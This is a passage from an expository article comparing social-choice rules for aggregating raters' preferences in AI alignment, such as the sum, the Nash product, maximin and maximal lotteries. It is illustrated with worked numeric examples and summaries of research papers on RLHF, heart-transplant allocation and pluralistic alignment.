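Doubling Ben's scale changes only the sum's answer. Maximin's answer stays the same because Ben isn't the worst-off person, but doubling Chloe's scale raises it to 3/8. Each of the other four rules keeps the same answer however we rescale individual raters, though each has a drawback.

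### Giving everyone the same range

With two options, adding rescaled utilities is the same as a majority vote. With more options, the rule keeps some information about how strongly each rater prefers one option to another. Suppose a blended policy, E, gives a plain answer followed by a warning, and is worth 7 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 2 to Chloe. Its rescaled total is $0.70+0.83+0.67=2.20$, compared with 2 for C and 1 for D. The rule picks E, although two of the three raters prefer C to E.

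Rescaling utilities, like rescaling dollar amounts, assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer adds a policy that mocks religion. Ben puts it 54 points below D and Chloe puts it 27 points below D, while Ana finds it as bad as C. Ben's range is now 60 and Chloe's is 30, so each one's preference for C over D shrinks to a tenth of a point. D then beats C by 2.8 to 2.

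In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used a normalised average to set priorities for allocating donor hearts. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare outcomes for the whole transplant system, described by six measures such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. After about 40 answers, their algorithm had estimated how much weight each person gave to each measure. The estimates correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers to ten further questions.

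The researchers put everyone's weights on a common scale and averaged them. Life years received an average weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28, and the distance a heart travels 0.04. They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved. The current US policy achieved 66%, and a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years achieved 92%. Because all the policies were scored by the averaged utility, these figures don't test whether averaging was the right way to combine the 26 views.

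Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging requires a common normalisation. They describe two: making each person's weights sum to one, or making the squares of those weights sum to one. Both describe a single person's preferences equally well, but they produce different averages. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six measures. Life years get 58% of the total weight under the first normalisation and 41% under the second, because the second gives more total weight to people who care about many measures.

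### Multiplying the gains

The Nash product avoids this problem. Doubling Ben's scale doubles the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

With two options, if $m$ out of $n$ people prefer D and $p$ is the probability of choosing D, the product is a constant times $p^m(1-p)^{n-m}$, which is largest at $p=m/n$. Each option is therefore chosen in proportion to the number of people who prefer it, however much they care. Ana would get D a third of the time whether her stake was 10 or 1,000. With more options, the rule can select a compromise such as the blended policy E, which has a product of 70, compared with about 27 for the best mixture of D and C.

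The product depends heavily on the zero point, however. Suppose zero marks a useless response instead of each person's less preferred policy. Ana still finds C useless, but D is worth 6 to Ben and 3 to Chloe, and C is worth 12 and 6. Everyone's stake in the choice is the same as before. The product is now

$$10p\cdot(12-6p)\cdot(6-3p)=180\,p\,(2-p)^2$$

and the best choice is $p=2/3$. D becomes twice as likely, because Ben and Chloe now have something to fall back on and Ana doesn't. If zero is the utility each person gets from the current cautious policy, no mixture gives all three a gain, and any move towards D makes Ben and Chloe worse off than without an agreement. The model then stays with C.

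Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. The Nash product therefore belongs to a family of rules that bend each person's utility before adding it up, so that gains count for less when a person already has a lot:

$$\sum_i\frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0$, this is the ordinary sum. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it ranks policies as the Nash product does, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches maximin.

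| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of D | 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

A slight bend changes the answer a lot because the two sides' totals, 10 and 9, are almost equal. The answer can depend on individual scales unless $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, doubling Ben's scale lowers the chance of D from 0.36 to 0.27.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then transformed the harmlessness reward before adding the two. With the settings that worked best in validation, a positive harmlessness reward $r$ became $\log(1+r)$ and a negative one became $2r$.

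For example, suppose one response scores 6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for both. The first has the higher plain sum, 3 to 2. After the transformation, the second has the higher sum, about 1.7 to 0.

Language model judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum 61% of the time for harmlessness and 52% of the time for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. The transformation also doubles the weight of negative harmlessness rewards, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the curve.

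The two rewards in this experiment represent qualities of a response, not people. Using the same curve on Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rewards would require a zero point and a unit for each person's reward, and comparisons don't determine either one.

### Raising the lowest utility

Maximin protects whoever is worst off, which can give a lot of influence to someone who hardly cares. Suppose a fourth rater, Dan, prefers C by 0.1. Maximin now requires $10p=0.1(1-p)$, so the chance of D falls from 23% to 1%. Adding a thousand more people like Ana wouldn't change the result.

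Caring more can also count against a person. If Ana's stake rose from 10 to 100, the chance of D would fall from 23% to 3%, because she would need D less often to reach the same level as Chloe. Rescaling everyone to the same range removes both effects, but the number of people on each side still doesn't matter. One person who prefers D would get it half the time even if a million others preferred C.

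*MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies trained for different preferences, describes maximin training as a generalisation of the weighted sum. For any policy, we can choose the weights that make its weighted sum as small as possible, and maximin picks the policy for which this smallest sum is largest. For the three raters, the weights at the maximin policy are 3/13 for Ana, 10/13 for Chloe and 0 for Ben, so a small change in Ben's utility makes no difference.

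*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to language-model training. The method first groups raters by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, refitting each reward model to its own raters, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the language model towards that group's preferences.

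In a small test with GPT-2 writing film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews but ignored length, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so neither group had to give up much in this test.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The method sorted 60 simulated raters into the correct two groups within four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on data with different mixtures of the two groups:

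| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a ten-to-one majority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. When GPT-4 judged the policies by the minority's standards, the policy trained on this reward model beat the original Tulu model 45% of the time, compared with 60% for the maximin policy. By the majority's standards, the figures were 55% and 57.5%. With only 50 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, but the minority did better under maximin in all three pairs of groups the researchers tried.

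The method's fitted rewards also contain an arbitrary judgment about who is worst off, because choices determine each group's rewards only up to a constant. More test prompts wouldn't solve this problem, but the harm limits of Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid it by measuring each person's losses from a baseline.

### Counting majorities

Maximal lotteries use only each person's preferences between pairs of responses, so they don't require comparing people's utilities. When majority preferences are circular, the result is a mixture of responses, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats as a record of unresolved disagreement. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced such a mixture by training a language model on circular preferences among three colours. The model named each colour about a third of the time.

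*Jackpot!* also cites a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system satisfying Arrow's axioms. The result is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it concerns choices between lotteries and restricts how people compare them.

Dispensing with intensity doesn't settle which rule to use. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which three standard voting rules pick three different winners. With the options renamed X, Y and Z, 23 people rank them as follows:

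| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Z has the highest Borda score, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, in which X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7. The ranked-pairs rule ignores the narrowest of these majorities, so Y wins. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 3/11, Y with probability 7/11 and Z with probability 1/11.

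Under the maximal lottery, an option's probability can also fall when someone ranks it higher. Suppose one of the two people who rank the options Z, Y, X moves X above Y. X now beats Y by 3 votes instead of 1, but its probability falls from 3/11 to 3/13, while Z's rises from 1/11 to 3/13.

Even with two options, majority rules are abrupt. If support for D rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, its probability under the maximal lottery jumps from 0 to 1. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. This is easy if developers know everyone's favourite, but they can't fully work this out from anonymous comparisons.

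Their method instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who like each response best. Those people would choose that response in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any alternative. The method makes each response's probability proportional to this limit. For D and C the limits are 1/3 and 2/3, so $p=1/3$, as with the Nash product.

If the blended policy E is also available, the limits are 1/3 for D, 1/3 for E and 2/3 for C. The method then gives D and E 1/4 each and C 1/2, although nobody ranks E first. On average, Ana and Ben each get 4.25 and Chloe gets 2. Always using E would give Ana 7, Ben 5 and Chloe 2, so two people would gain and nobody would lose. Kim and colleagues prove that their method is Pareto efficient in the sense that it favours a response everyone prefers, but its mixtures can still be inefficient in expected utility.

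Proportional representation also conflicts with majority rule. A rule that always picks a response that wins a majority against every alternative must give Ana's favourite a probability of zero. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts the rule gradually from one aim to the other.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate measured how often people preferred the chosen film to a random one. The representation score measured how well the most under-represented group was represented, where 1 would mean a probability equal to that group's share. Ordinary pooled training had a win rate of 77.8% and a representation score of 0. The fully proportional version had a win rate of 59.9% and a representation score of 0.49.

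They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared the results with direct preference optimisation:

| Preferences about | Proportional method, win rate | Representation | Direct preference optimisation, win rate | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

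The colour preferences were simulated. In the other two tests, GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and sorted the responses. The method improved representation in all three tests, but in the colour test the worst-served group still got less than a tenth of its share, and in the expertise test the improvement was very small. Kim and colleagues call the findings initial evidence.

### Which compromises do people judge fair?

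If no rule avoids value judgments, developers could ask people which results they consider fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals shortened waiting or travel times, lengthened lives or reduced the cost of a medical visit. One example used these savings:

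| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | \$51 | \$1 | \$1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | \$1 | \$101 | \$101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | \$51 | \$51 | \$51 | 153 | 132,651 |

When the two rules disagreed, as they do here, participants who saw only the numbers picked the Nash product's choice in 116 of their 216 answers, the sum's choice in 37, and the remaining proposal in the rest. With charts to help, participants picked the Nash product's choice in between 145 and 165 answers and the sum's in between 24 and 38. They also preferred the Nash product's choice to the choices of maximin and of a sum with a penalty for inequality.

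The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, participants without charts picked it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a proposal every group could accept.

The results don't show that people favour multiplying utilities as such. Participants saw every group's benefits in the same units, so they could compare them directly. Which proposal has the highest product also depends on the baseline from which savings are measured. If every group saved an extra \$100 under all three proposals, the second proposal would have the highest product instead of the third, even though the differences between the proposals would be the same. Participants were judging proposals for other people, so their answers are evidence about fairness rather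 than about what they would want for themselves.

Moore and colleagues estimate that the sum and the product disagree in 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, the survey of trolley problems, and in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values relevant to everyday dilemmas. They warn that these figures are rough because the rates depend on how the values are turned into numbers.

### Letting people have different models

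All these rules assume that Ana, Ben and Chloe must share one policy. If each can have their own, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, the total is 19, compared with 10 for the best shared policy.

Personalisation requires the developer to know what each user wants. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that custom instructions, settings and memory of past conversations could supply this information. They prove that if these sources reveal nothing about a user's preferences, personalisation offers no better worst-case guarantee than a shared policy.

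A developer could also replace the single reward model with several, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The set is calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the share of models preferring the first matches the share of people who do. For D and C, one model with a weight of 1/3 could favour D, and another with a weight of 2/3 could favour C. Each model then produces its own policy. The number of models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average calibration error the developer will accept. The method doesn't require rater IDs.

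Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the models represent views people hold. Suppose half of the raters like short, cautious answers best, and the other half rank all responses in the opposite order, with long, direct answers first. Every comparison then splits evenly. A pair of models in which one favours short, direct answers and the other has the reverse ranking would also be perfectly calibrated, although neither would match any rater's views.

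The developer also has to decide which policy each user gets. If users can choose, Ana can have D while Ben and Chloe have C. If the developer instead draws a policy at random for each response, all three get D a third of the time, so their preferences conflict again.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest an intermediate option, in which a voting rule selects several answers and the model lists them in one response. This works when people disagree about which answer they want to read, but it doesn't help if Ben objects to the plain answer appearing at all.

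Personalisation can't fully remove a conflict when one person's model affects someone else. Donor hearts are an extreme case, since two people's allocation policies can't give the same heart to different patients. With language models, personalisation may remove part of the conflict. Suppose only 2 of Ben's 6 points concern the answers he reads himself, and the other 4 concern what Ana might do with plain answers from her own model. Ben then loses 4 points if Ana gets the direct policy, even if he keeps the cautious one.

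Chloe no longer has a stake in the decision, because her 3 points depend only on her own model. But the developer still has to weigh Ana's 10 against Ben's 4. The sum would always give Ana the direct policy. The Nash product, with each person's worse outcome as zero, would give it to her half the time, and a majority vote between Ana and Ben would tie.
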